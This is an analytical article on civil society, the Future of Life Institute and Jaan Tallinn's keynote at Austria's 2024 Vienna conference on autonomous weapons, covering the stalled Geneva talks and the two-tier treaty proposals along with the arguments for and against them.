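# Stop Killer Robots and Civil Society at the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons

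## Why did campaigners want a conference outside the Geneva talks?

On 29 and 30 April 2024, the Austrian foreign ministry hosted a conference at the Hofburg palace in Vienna titled "Humanity at the Crossroads: Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Challenge of Regulation". More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states. In a later submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria called it the largest global gathering on the subject so far. By then, diplomats had discussed these weapons in Geneva for ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) without starting to negotiate any rules. Campaigners for a ban put most of the blame on the CCW's decision-making process.

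### The weapons and the vocabulary

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor data, without further human intervention. For example, a sentry gun is remote-controlled if a soldier watches the camera feed and decides when to fire, but it is an autonomous weapons system if the soldier sets it to fire at anything its sensors register as a person and then walks away. Richard Moyes, director of the British group Article 36, told an Austrian conference in 2021 that the technology for killing people automatically was already available "in sentry guns and the like", but that militaries had not adopted the practice (Moyes 2021, *International law and safeguarding human control*). Campaigners call such weapons killer robots. UN documents mostly call them "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but Austria omits "lethal" because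 international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) protects civilians against injury as well as death.

Meaningful human control means that people understand a weapon and its context, and limit its use, well enough to judge its effects and take responsibility for them. For the sentry gun, that would mean the soldier knows what triggers it and who is likely to pass, and leaves it running only for a set time over a set area.

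Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate all others. Austria's version would prohibit weapons whose effects nobody can adequately explain, predict or control, and weapons that select people as targets in a way that violates human dignity.

### The organisations

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition launched in 2013, has led the public campaign for a treaty. By the time of the Vienna conference, it had more than 250 member groups in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024). Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses around the world, co-founded the coalition. Article 36, a much smaller organization, works on the law of weapons. It is named after the article of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review whether a new weapon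 is lawful.

Unlike these groups, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian body with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions, and it is not a member of the campaign. It followed the Geneva talks from the start, and in May 2021 it called for binding rules that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and strictly limit the rest. Governments can discount a demand from activists more easily than the same demand from the ICRC. Bruun treated the announcement as significant in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

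The Future of Life Institute is an American non-profit that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, took part in the treaty diplomacy from 2023. Its co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, gave the keynote in Vienna.

### How one state can stop a mandate

The CCW is a framework whose bans and limits are set out in protocols, such as those on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* explains that a ban on autonomous weapons would be another protocol. The convention's states must agree on a mandate before negotiating a protocol, and they decide by consensus, so any one state can block it.

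The talks opened in May 2014 as an informal meeting of experts, which states repeated in 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they set up the Group of Governmental Experts, a body open to every state in the convention, and it has led the discussions since 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles. Among them are that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans, not machines, remain responsible for their use. Little followed. Anja Dahlmann, a researcher at the Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy in Hamburg, told a webinar shortly before the Vienna conference that the group had made hardly any progress towards binding rules since 2019 and that she saw little reason to expect a change, as VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024) reports. (The VCDNP is the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation.)

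A mandate needs consensus twice. The expert group must first agree on its report, including any recommendation about what to do next. The states in the convention must then adopt the mandate, either at their yearly meeting or at a review conference held every five years. An objection at the first stage removes the recommendation from the report, and an objection at the second blocks the mandate even if the whole group recommended it. States that want a treaty must then choose between no talks and whatever wording the objectors will accept.

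The group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any previous year. Its chair, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, drafted a report with a two-tier structure and a new mandate for 2022 to "negotiate an instrument". Delegations disagreed over the word "instrument". Several wanted the mandate to cover a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or protocol that obliges the states that join it. Others complained that even "instrument" on its own leaned too far towards a binding one, and Russia wanted simply to renew the 2019 mandate. On 8 December, the last day, the disputed content was cut from the report, which went forward with no recommendation on a mandate. Stop Killer Robots' *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference* (2021) blamed a small group of states that included the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia.

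The review conference opened five days later. States there could not agree to negotiate either, and on 17 December they instead instructed the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. They gave the group ten days of meetings in 2022, if funding allowed.

Decisions by consensus leave no record of votes, so it is hard to say exactly which countries blocked what. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Military Powers Stymie Ban* (2021) mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for the outcome of the review conference. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), which relied on unnamed sources who followed the talks, listed Russia, India and the United States among the doubters. Those three countries appear in every account. The campaigners also claimed that a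 majority of countries wanted a treaty. Human Rights Watch could name 40 countries that had individually called for new law, at a time when the convention had 125 parties, and one of the 40, China, wanted the law to cover only the use of the weapons. There is a majority only if one also counts the dozens of countries that had backed the goal through statements by regional groups and the Non-Aligned Movement, which is a weaker kind of commitment.

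Among the objectors, the United States argued that autonomous weapons could be more accurate and could protect people in combat. It proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which few states supported. Russia held that existing humanitarian law was enough. Moving to another forum would remove the veto but would not resolve these disagreements, and delegates in Vienna would debate whether the move was worthwhile.

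By the end of the 2021 conference, Human Rights Watch was calling for an independent process like those that had produced the treaties against antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions, in which willing states negotiated without waiting for the rest. Article 36 was just as harsh about the CCW but thought complaining about the convention's procedures was pointless. It advised friendly governments to build a collective voice for a treaty instead of haggling over the wording of an inadequate mandate.

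The Geneva talks made a little progress before the Vienna conference. In November 2023, states told the group to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to UNODA, but left open what sort of instrument it might be. The consensus rule remained, and in November 2026 it again allowed Russia to block formal negotiations, with the talks now running to 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*.

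### The route to Vienna

Austria still aimed to help the Geneva talks with its first conference on the subject, held online on 15 and 16 September 2021. The foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, hoped it would be a first step in a longer process leading to a treaty. Phil Twyford, New Zealand's disarmament minister, wanted to give the CCW every possible chance, and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged states to redouble their efforts there. However, when someone in the audience asked how to define human control, Moyes answered that it mattered more to bring together a group of states prepared to lead, and to let the definition come out of the drafting. *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban* (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021) gives a detailed account of the two days. But that support came from a panel Austria had picked, and the military powers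 showed little of it at the review conference three months later.

After that, states took the issue to other forums. In October 2022 Austria delivered a joint statement on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament. On 23 and 24 February 2023 Costa Rica hosted the first regional conference on autonomous weapons, where Tegmark spoke and 33 Latin American and Caribbean states met to promote a binding treaty and issued the Belén Communiqué. Future of Life Institute's *February 2023 Newsletter* (2023) described the conference as "gradually sidelining the UN forum in Geneva", a blunter account of its purpose than governments usually gave. Luxembourg hosted a meeting of governments and other participants in April. Meetings followed in Trinidad and Tobago in September, and later in the Philippines and Sierra Leone. Most of these meetings ended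 in a communiqué calling for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, and no state from outside the region could veto the text.

The campaign's 2026 deadline for a finished treaty dates from 5 October 2023. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called on world leaders to "launch negotiations of a new legally binding instrument" and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026". They wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict. For all others, they wanted limits on where, when and for how long users may operate them, on the types of target and on the scale of force. They conceded that existing law already restricts every weapon, but said that without a specific agreement states can hold different views about how its general rules apply to autonomous ones. In August 2026, close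 to the deadline, the two were still asking for negotiations to begin, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on the subject, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), on 22 December 2023, eleven weeks after the appeal. Austria had put forward the text, better known as Resolution 78/241, with a cross-regional group of states. It passed with 152 votes for, 4 against and 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against it, and the abstainers included China, Israel, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

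The 152 votes that campaigners often cite were for a UN General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. In it, states asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of governments, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report to the Assembly's next session, where the subject would be on the agenda. They did not call for negotiations, and they identified the expert group in Geneva as the main place for the work to continue. The United States and the United Kingdom could therefore support the resolution without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. The Assembly's voting record lists both in favour, two years after Stop Killer Robots had accused them of blocking a mandate in Geneva.

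Even so, the resolution helped treaty supporters in ways the CCW could not. The General Assembly decides by vote, so Russia's vote against the resolution did not stop it. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat in Geneva who worked on the resolution, pointed out in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the Secretary-General's report would include the views of all UN members, not only the 126 parties to the CCW. Human Rights Watch also liked the Assembly because states could use it to discuss ethics, human rights law, proliferation and the risk of an arms race, which the Geneva talks had largely neglected.

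By the spring of 2024 there were two camps, and each held its own meeting. On 19 and 20 March, at the University of Maryland, the US State Department gathered about 150 participants from nearly all of the 52 countries that had signed its Political Declaration on the military use of AI. Klare (2024), in *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up*, stressed that the declaration's commitments are voluntary and that there is no penalty for breaking them. The Austrian meeting six weeks later included binding rules as a topic on its agenda.

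People disagreed about how far Vienna was meant as a break with Geneva. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* welcomed it as a chance to advance the debate outside a deadlocked CCW. According to VCDNP's summary in *The Way Forward on Autonomous Weapons after the Vienna Conference* (2024), a commentary by Alexander Hoppenbrouwers, a research intern at the Vienna Center, argued that Austria wanted to push states to break with the existing discussions. Austria itself was more tactful and kept praising the expert group's work.

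Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian foreign ministry's director for disarmament, said at the webinar in April that his government wanted a broader discussion than the group's mandate allowed, with more states and more of civil society taking part. Austria would write a Chair's Summary on its own authority, rather than have delegates negotiate a final document, and would send it to the Secretary-General for his report. Kmentt hoped the conference would prompt other governments to send in their views too. According to the official announcement, the conference aimed to raise international awareness of autonomous weapons and the problems they pose, and to build momentum for "the creation of an international legal and normative framework".

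## What did campaigners and AI-safety figures do in Vienna?

Civil society's programme in Vienna lasted three days, one more than the governments'. On Sunday 28 April 2024, Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and the Dutch peace organisation PAX held a forum called "Action at the Crossroads" at the Palais Wertheim. On Monday and Tuesday, campaigners attended Austria's conference at the Hofburg, where they sat on panels, took part in lunchtime events and spoke from the floor. The speakers also included a few people who had come to the subject through worries about advanced AI, among them Jaan Tallinn, who gave the keynote.

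### The forum on 28 April

Article 36 wrote that the organisers held the forum in partnership with the Austrian government. On its conference page, copied on the site Sharing4Good, the foreign ministry described the forum as independent of the conference. Both can be true, since a government can help with an event without running it. The forum had its own registration and was open to the public.

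It ran from ten in the morning until seven in the evening, in four parallel streams. "Activism through Art" was meant to show campaigners how to interest people who would never read a treaty proposal. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Action at the Crossroads*, the stream offered a virtual-reality experience, posters for the coalition's film *Immoral Code* and a photo opportunity with a "friendly robot campaigner". Its main exhibit, "Automated by Design", dealt with digital dehumanisation, the campaigners' term for reducing people to data and using it to make decisions that harm them.

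The "Not the Terminator" stream covered the basics. Stop Killer Robots (2024) planned a panel to discuss what counts as an autonomous weapon and identify where people working on the issue still lacked a shared understanding. Speakers on another panel were to compare military and civilian automation and discuss why regulation lags behind both. The stream also covered the practical problem of monitoring which weapons armies are developing and using.

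The digital dehumanisation stream had the more definite policy aim of explaining why a treaty should prohibit machines that target people. Its organisers placed autonomous weapons at one end of a range of automated harms, some of them far from any battlefield. Sanya Rajpal of Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation that belongs to the coalition, spoke on the human rights panel. Soka Gakkai International's *SGI at 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems* records that Rajpal's colleague Hayato Yamashita spoke at a workshop on religious perspectives. Workshop participants were also to work out how to build relationships with faith leaders and how those leaders could influence diplomacy.

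Campaigners planned their advocacy in the fourth stream, "The Human Solution: New International Law". They were to leave with plans for winning over politicians, mobilising the public and setting expectations for the year's diplomatic meetings. One session covered lobbying parliaments, and a workshop examined what discussing the weapons regionally had achieved at each of four of the recent regional meetings. Jody Williams, who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, was to talk about why this was the moment to act.

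The most urgent item for 2024 was the UN Secretary-General's consultation, which the General Assembly had requested in December 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Building Momentum on Autonomous Weapons* gave 25 May as the deadline for contributions. That left campaigners just under four weeks after the forum to write their own submissions and press governments to send theirs.

### Civil society at the Hofburg

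On the opening day, Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, posted that more than 900 guests from 142 states were attending, and The Decoder reported almost 900 participants. Austria later gave the final figure as over 1,000, so the lower numbers were probably early counts. Stop Killer Robots brought 60 campaigners, according to the group's *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*.

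The Austrian Foreign Ministry's provisional programme, *Humanity at the Crossroads*, had the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, opening the conference with Schallenberg. The ministry later changed the opening. *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists Schallenberg first, then Monsignor Giuseppe Francone for the Holy See, then Tallinn.

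Two high-level panels each included one AI-safety figure among ministers and senior officials. Tallinn was on one with Spoljaric, who called for explicit bans, and the foreign ministers of Austria, Bangladesh and Costa Rica. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, was on the other with Nakamitsu and the foreign ministers of Albania and Sierra Leone.

Four expert panels followed, with five speakers each. Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, spoke on the first, about emerging technology and the future of conflict. The second, on human control and accountability under the law, included Cordula Dröge, the ICRC's chief legal officer, and Richard Moyes of Article 36. Ermert reported in *More speed required in regulating autonomous weapons systems* that Moyes told the audience an attacker need not understand every algorithm in a weapon but must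 be able to judge what the weapon will do in a particular situation. Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, argued on the same panel against banning a list of weapons. He wanted rules about what a weapon does at each stage of finding and attacking a target, because otherwise people would wrongly label air defences such as the Patriot as killer robots.

Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Future of Life Institute's futures programme, was on the fourth panel, which covered human relations with technology more widely, including lessons from civilian AI and the risk of an arms race. None of the speakers on the third panel, about human dignity and the ethics of algorithms, represented a campaigning group. That is odd, because the coalition had devoted a whole stream of its forum to the processing of people as data.

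Lunch on both days lasted at least an hour and a half to leave time for side events and stalls. At one side event, Moyes discussed states' legal reviews of new weapons, which he thought would be a key tool for applying a treaty but could not replace one. The "Automated by Design" exhibition, first shown at the Palais Wertheim, was also on display during the conference.

The ministry set aside two and a half hours on the last afternoon for statements from the floor. Reaching Critical Will lists 56 delegations and six civil society groups as speakers, so if the sessions kept to time, each had less than two and a half minutes on average. Stop Killer Robots spoke third, after the Philippines and Mexico and well before the United States, China and Russia. The other five groups spoke after all the delegations: Article 36, which urged willing states to start negotiating, the Women's International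 League for Peace and Freedom, Amnesty International, the youth organisation Encode Justice and Soka Gakkai International.

Human Rights Watch attended but is not on the list of speakers. Two days after the conference, its arms campaigns director, Steve Goose, called on governments to send their views to the UN and to back a new treaty.

### How the Future of Life Institute came to the issue

The institute had worked on autonomous weapons for almost a decade by then. In July 2015 it published an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk also signed. The signatories expected an arms race to make such weapons cheap and plentiful because they would require no rare materials. They also thought the weapons would be well suited to assassinations and to selectively killing members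 of an ethnic group.

Two years later the institute and the computer scientist Stuart Russell turned that warning into a short film, *Slaughterbots*, in which swarms of palm-sized drones use facial recognition to hunt down politicians and students. *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes in Ukraine* (Tirone, 2024) reports that more than 1.6 million people had seen it by the time of the conference. "The future of slaughter bots is here," Aguirre said in Vienna.

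In March 2024 the institute launched a public database of autonomous weapons and a newsletter about them. *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!* (Munro and Hehir, 2026) describes the newsletter's readers as mainly policymakers, journalists and diplomats. The institute supported the meeting of West African states in Freetown on 17 and 18 April and sent two staff members. The states agreed there on a common position in favour of a treaty. That spring the institute was also looking for someone to build demonstrations of autonomous drone swarms.

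Tallinn, Aguirre and Javorsky filled four speaking slots between them in Vienna, including the keynote. No other non-governmental organisation had more than two. Delegates may not have noticed this, because the organisers billed Tallinn as a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a University of Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival.

Austria had its own reason to want such speakers, because having an AI expert in the room strengthened its comparison between autonomous weapons and the atomic bomb. Schallenberg described autonomous weapons as "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bombs and later argued for controls on them. Alexander Kmentt, who organised the conference for the ministry, told Weiss in *At the Crossroads* that scientists including Oppenheimer and Einstein had pushed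 for regulation after Hiroshima, and that AI experts were now giving similar warnings. Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind, spoke as someone who knew the industry.

The institute had an interest in calling out governments that hesitated, so its own account of the conference needs to be read with some care. Munro and Hehir wrote soon afterwards that discussions had covered topics the Geneva talks often ignored, including the risk of genocide. They also wrote that Norway's state secretary, Eivind Vad Petersson, had taken a position similar to Russia's, that existing humanitarian law is enough. Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* contradicts this. It reported Petersson as saying that existing law already applies but that states need a new binding instrument to clarify how, and another to ban weapons outside any human control.

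### Tallinn's keynote

Tallinn began the speech by asking the audience to "be wary of those who promise precision and predictability in systems using AI", according to DailyAI. As examples of machines choosing the wrong object, Tallinn cited an AI system that mistook a referee's bald head for a football and self-driving cars that killed pedestrians because they could not recognise jaywalking. The first happened in Scottish football in 2020, when an automatic camera kept following an assistant referee instead of the ball. The second matches the death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. American investigators found that Uber's test car had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

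Tallinn also said that accidental errors by autonomous weapons could start "the kinds of wars that should never be waged". If a weapon on a tense border fires at a patrol by mistake, the government on the other side cannot tell whether the attack was a malfunction or an order. It may also have its own autonomous weapons, ready to fire back before anyone can call.

Tallinn's last point was meant to answer manufacturers who might say that better engineering would solve the problems he had raised. He argued that even weapons that could "perfectly distinguish between humans" would make it "significantly easier to carry out genocides and targeted killings" of people with particular characteristics.

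In this step, the harm comes from weapons that work as intended. A government that wants to destroy a group has to find its members and find people willing to kill them. Informers and official records have helped identify victims in the past, but the need for willing killers has sometimes held governments back, since soldiers can refuse, desert or talk afterwards. A weapon that recognises its victims and needs no one to pull the trigger would ease both problems. One with poor recognition would be less useful to such a government, because it would also kill the government's supporters. The drones in *Slaughterbots* are also frightening because they hit their intended targets.

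The speech ended with the hopeful point that countries had stepped out of arms races before and could do so again. On the high-level panel, Tallinn was more pointed and called the Geneva talks "completely paralysed". Tallinn also told the conference that Silicon Valley's incentives "might not be aligned with the rest of humanity". That supports the opening warning, since the companies promising precision are often the ones selling it. The Decoder reported that Tallinn regards autonomous weapons as an existential threat to humanity. The keynote's three steps lead to wars and massacres, which are reason enough for a treaty but fall short of extinction.

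### Could precise weapons spare civilians?

The main reply to Tallinn is that a precise weapon could save civilian lives. The United States had long made this case in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #79 Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports that company representatives made it again at a UN internet governance meeting in 2025, where technical experts answered with warnings about system failures and bias. The strongest version of this argument is that soldiers get tired, frightened and angry, and shoot at the wrong people, while a machine has no life of its own to protect and can hold fire until the target is clear. On this view, weapons should be judged against the human error rate, and one that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do is an improvement even if it still makes some.

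The reply seriously weakens Tallinn's first step. A camera that follows a bald head and a car that kills a pedestrian show that AI makes mistakes, sometimes ones no person would make, but not that it makes more mistakes than people. Human drivers kill pedestrians every day. To answer the reply, Tallinn would have needed to compare how often AI and people make mistakes.

Cummings (2026) offers better evidence for the first step than those anecdotes. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings argues that weapons will inherit the reliability problems of self-driving cars, such as poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until conditions change. These problems are likely to be worse in war than in traffic, because an enemy will try to fool the sensors. But Cummings calls for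 rigorous governance and testing, which someone who believes in precise weapons could also support.

The reply is only partly effective against the second step. Fewer errors mean fewer accidental attacks, but two accurate weapons can still escalate a crisis if each responds to the other exactly as its designers intended. The danger then comes from the speed of the exchange.

The reply does not answer the genocide argument, and better recognition would make that danger worse. How much worse depends on who gets the weapons. An army that tries to obey the law might use precision to spare civilians, while a government persecuting a minority would use it to find members of that minority. Anyone who defends autonomous weapons for their precision has to assume that such armies will keep the technology from such governments. Tallinn's side thinks that unlikely because the parts are so cheap. In March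 2024, Munro and Hehir reported that a man had described on X how he built a drone at home that could track a chosen person and kill them with a small explosive charge.

A dispute in 2026 showed the weakness of opposing these weapons on reliability alone. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that they were not reliable enough and that the law did not provide proper oversight. Munro and Hehir pointed out that the company did not oppose such weapons in the future. An objection based on errors loses force as errors become rarer, but Tallinn's last step does not have this problem.

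Tallinn's argument is also limited to weapons that target people, since a missile interceptor can't be used to commit genocide. Patricia Lewis of the think tank Chatham House made a similar distinction in Vienna when she asked for "more Iron Domes, not more Lavenders". Iron Dome shoots down rockets, while Lavender is an Israeli program that picks out people as targets, according to press reports that Israel disputes. Tallinn's argument therefore supports a ban on targeting people much better than a ban on all autonomous weapons. Article 36 interpreted it that way and singled out the keynote's emphasis on targeting people.

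A treaty might not stop the people Tallinn fears. A government planning genocide is already prepared to break the most serious prohibition in international law, so it would hardly respect a new one on weapons. A treaty could still make the weapons scarce by keeping companies from mass-producing them. But Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, told reporters in Vienna that students with a 3D printer and basic programming skills can already make drones capable of causing widespread casualties. Tinoco offered this as a reason for new rules, though it also suggests they would be hard to enforce.

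## What treaty did they ask for, and how strong is their case?

All five organisations wanted a two-tier treaty with much the same contents. *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric to the Vienna Conference* (Spoljaric, 2024), delivered to ministers there, gives the shortest version. It called for explicit bans on autonomous weapons that target people directly and on unpredictable ones, such as those run by opaque machine-learning algorithms. It also called for clear restrictions on the design and use of all other autonomous weapons.

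The groups put the details in writing that spring and summer. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March, comes close to a draft treaty. The Secretary-General's consultation also received Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024), Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) and a submission from Human Rights Watch (2024). The Future of Life Institute published *A Diplomat's Guide to Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) in August.

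| | What to prohibit | How to regulate the rest | Where to negotiate | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Killer Robots | Weapons that target people; weapons without meaningful human control | Users must understand the weapon and its surroundings, and limit it in time and space | Under a General Assembly mandate | 2026 |
| Human Rights Watch | The same, including development and production | Similar duties, possibly with reporting and verification | General Assembly or a stand-alone process | 2026 |
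| Article 36 | Use against people; weapons that users cannot understand or limit | Users must understand the weapon, assess the context, and limit duration and area | Any forum open to all states where no single country has a veto | Urgently, no date given |
| ICRC | Weapons triggered by people or aimed at them; unpredictable weapons | Limits on targets, place, time and number of attacks; human supervision | No forum named in 2024 | 2026 |
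| Future of Life Institute | Weapons that target people; weapons without meaningful human control | Limits on time and place | General Assembly | Cites the UN and ICRC call for 2026 |

The campaigners and the ICRC differ in wording mainly on human control. The campaigners want the treaty to require it by name, while the ICRC says the principle should guide the drafting even if the phrase never appears. The ICRC's approach could make a deal easier with the United States, which refuses to use the term "meaningful human control".

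The groups also disagree about how much the treaty should contain. Article 36 wants a short text with general rules that governments would apply to particular technologies as they appear. The ICRC wants more engineering detail. For example, a weapon that its user cannot switch off in time would need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup that disables it. Human Rights Watch wants the bans to apply in peacetime as well as war, because police forces could use the same machines.

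### From human control to two tiers

The group Article 36 treats an autonomous weapons system as a process rather than a type of object. An armed drone is part of such a system when a separate computer and sensors choose its target, but not when a human operator does. Article 36 would therefore put the duties on the people using the system, who would have to understand it, assess the context and limit its use.

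These duties depend on one another. A user who knows that a weapon attacks any large, hot, moving vehicle must also know whether buses use the road to tell what it will hit. Checking the road shows what is there now, but not what will be there tomorrow or ten kilometres away, so the limits on time and area keep the weapon within the situation the user has assessed. If nobody can say what triggers a weapon, its user cannot meet the duty to understand it, and Article 36 proposes banning such weapons. Stop Killer Robots adds that users should also be able to explain an attack's effects afterwards.

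Some warships can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, using systems such as the American Aegis and Phalanx. The crew knows what kind of object the system reacts to and controls when and where it is on, and the system targets missiles, not people. Article 36 therefore sees no risk of a ban on such defences, but they would still have to follow the treaty's rules. Those rules would matter because predictable systems also make mistakes. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members, after the system classified the plane as an anti-radar missile.

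The treaty would ban a drone that circles over a town for six hours and attacks anything whose heat and shape match an armed adult. The ban would apply because the drone's target profile, the sensor pattern that triggers an attack, represents people. It would apply even if the operator understood the drone perfectly.

If the army reprogrammed the drone to look for tanks, the ban on targeting people would no longer apply. The operator would have to be able to predict what the drone would do. The ICRC would restrict it to targets that are military by nature, which include tanks but not civilian lorries that soldiers have borrowed. The ICRC would also limit the drone's operating area, flying time and number of attacks, and would want the operator to be able to call it off wherever feasible.

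Article 36 compares this distinction to the one between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines. The distinction is fairly easy to apply, but it leaves a gap because tanks have people inside. A drone that targets tanks can kill the crew without sensing a person, and it may not detect that they are trying to surrender.

### The arguments for new rules

The legal argument rests mainly on proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attacking a tank in an empty field is easy to justify, but attacking the same tank beside a full school may be unlawful. A commander who sends out an autonomous weapon does not know exactly which tank it will find, or where or when. Spoljaric asked in Vienna how anyone could judge proportionality on that basis.

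The ICRC's submission says the law requires users to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not always mean controlling the weapon directly at every stage. In the ICRC's view, users can sometimes meet this requirement with autonomous weapons, so it would ban only some of them and restrict the others.

Human Rights Watch makes a weaker version of the argument, that the machines would lack the human judgement to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The United States replied well to this in its submission to the Secretary-General, arguing that the law puts duties on people, not machines, so a weapon does not have to make legal judgements. But that reply does not answer Spoljaric, who was asking what the person using the weapon can know.

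Human Rights Watch also fears that nobody would be held responsible for unlawful killings. Prosecutors usually have to show that the accused intended or foresaw the harm, which is hard if the operator could neither predict nor control the attack. Human Rights Watch thinks a conviction would arguably be unfair in such a case, and it also sees obstacles to suing manufacturers. This is a good reason to ban unpredictable weapons. It is a much weaker reason to ban predictable ones, such as a ship's missile defence, because the officer who switched the system on is easy to find. States also remain responsible for what their armed forces do, even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

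The argument from digital dehumanisation is meant to justify banning weapons that target people, even when users have full control of them. *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2024 article that supports the campaign, lists weight, heat-shape, movement and biometrics as examples of data that could mark someone as a target. Stop Killer Robots argues that this reduces people, whether soldiers or civilians, to objects. It also warns that biased training data could put groups already harmed by automated decisions in even more danger.

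The warning about bias is weaker if engineers can remove the bias. Removing it would not weaken the objection about dignity, but supporters of that objection have to explain why being killed by an algorithm is more degrading than being killed by an artillery shell, whose crew may know nothing about the people it kills. Human Rights Watch's best answer comes from the late UN investigator Christof Heyns, who said that a machine fires without being able to consider whether there is another way out. The artillery crew could at least have decided not to fire. Anyone who cares only about how many people die will find this unconvincing.

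The ICRC has a more practical reason for the same ban. A soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon was launched may be wounded or trying to surrender when it arrives. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of illegal attacks. This is the best argument for the ban because attacking someone who has clearly surrendered is already illegal, so people can accept it even if they are unmoved by appeals to dignity.

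The treaty would not cover one of the campaigners' main examples. In the civil society statements on the last afternoon, Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 cited reports about Israel's AI-powered target suggestion systems in Gaza as evidence of how urgent it was to put human control into law (Minor, 2024, *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*). But Stop Killer Robots concedes that these systems are not autonomous weapons, since a person still decides whether to attack. The United States observes that an operator who approves a machine's recommendations by reflex exercises little judgement, if any. A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little to address that problem.

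### The objections to a treaty

The United States' main objection is that existing humanitarian law already provides the necessary prohibitions and regulations. It says militaries have used systems such as Aegis and Patriot for decades without legal controversy.

The United States, together with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, proposed draft articles in Geneva that also have two tiers. But the weapons they would ban, such as those designed to target or terrorise civilians, are already illegal. The articles would not stop a drone hunting people over a town if its users meant to hit soldiers and took the required precautions.

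Spoljaric answered that humanitarian law is not static, and that states had adopted seven new treaties in this field in the previous three decades. This shows that states can add to the law, but not that they need to do so here. The 2023 joint appeal gives a better reason, which is that governments disagree about how the existing rules apply. Minor added that without a treaty, the countries using these weapons would set the norms through their own practice. The United States accepts part of this argument, since it also wants states to spell out how the law applies. The remaining dispute is over whether the result should be binding and whether it should ban targeting people.

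The United States and Britain preferred voluntary commitments. Breaking Defense (2023) reported an American fear that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving technology in the countries that obeyed it. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch replied after the Vienna conference that voluntary measures "only pave the way for a future of automated killing", but he offered little evidence for this prediction. The Future of Life Institute objected more concretely that the American political declaration recommends no prohibitions on autonomous weapons. A government could therefore follow the declaration and still build autonomous drones that target people.

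The conference's organiser, Alexander Kmentt, raised a more surprising objection. He told Tirone that classical arms control "doesn't work" here because autonomous weapons are a combination of dual-use (civilian and military) technologies, not a single weapon. Tirone took him to imply that countries might have to settle for export controls and existing humanitarian law.

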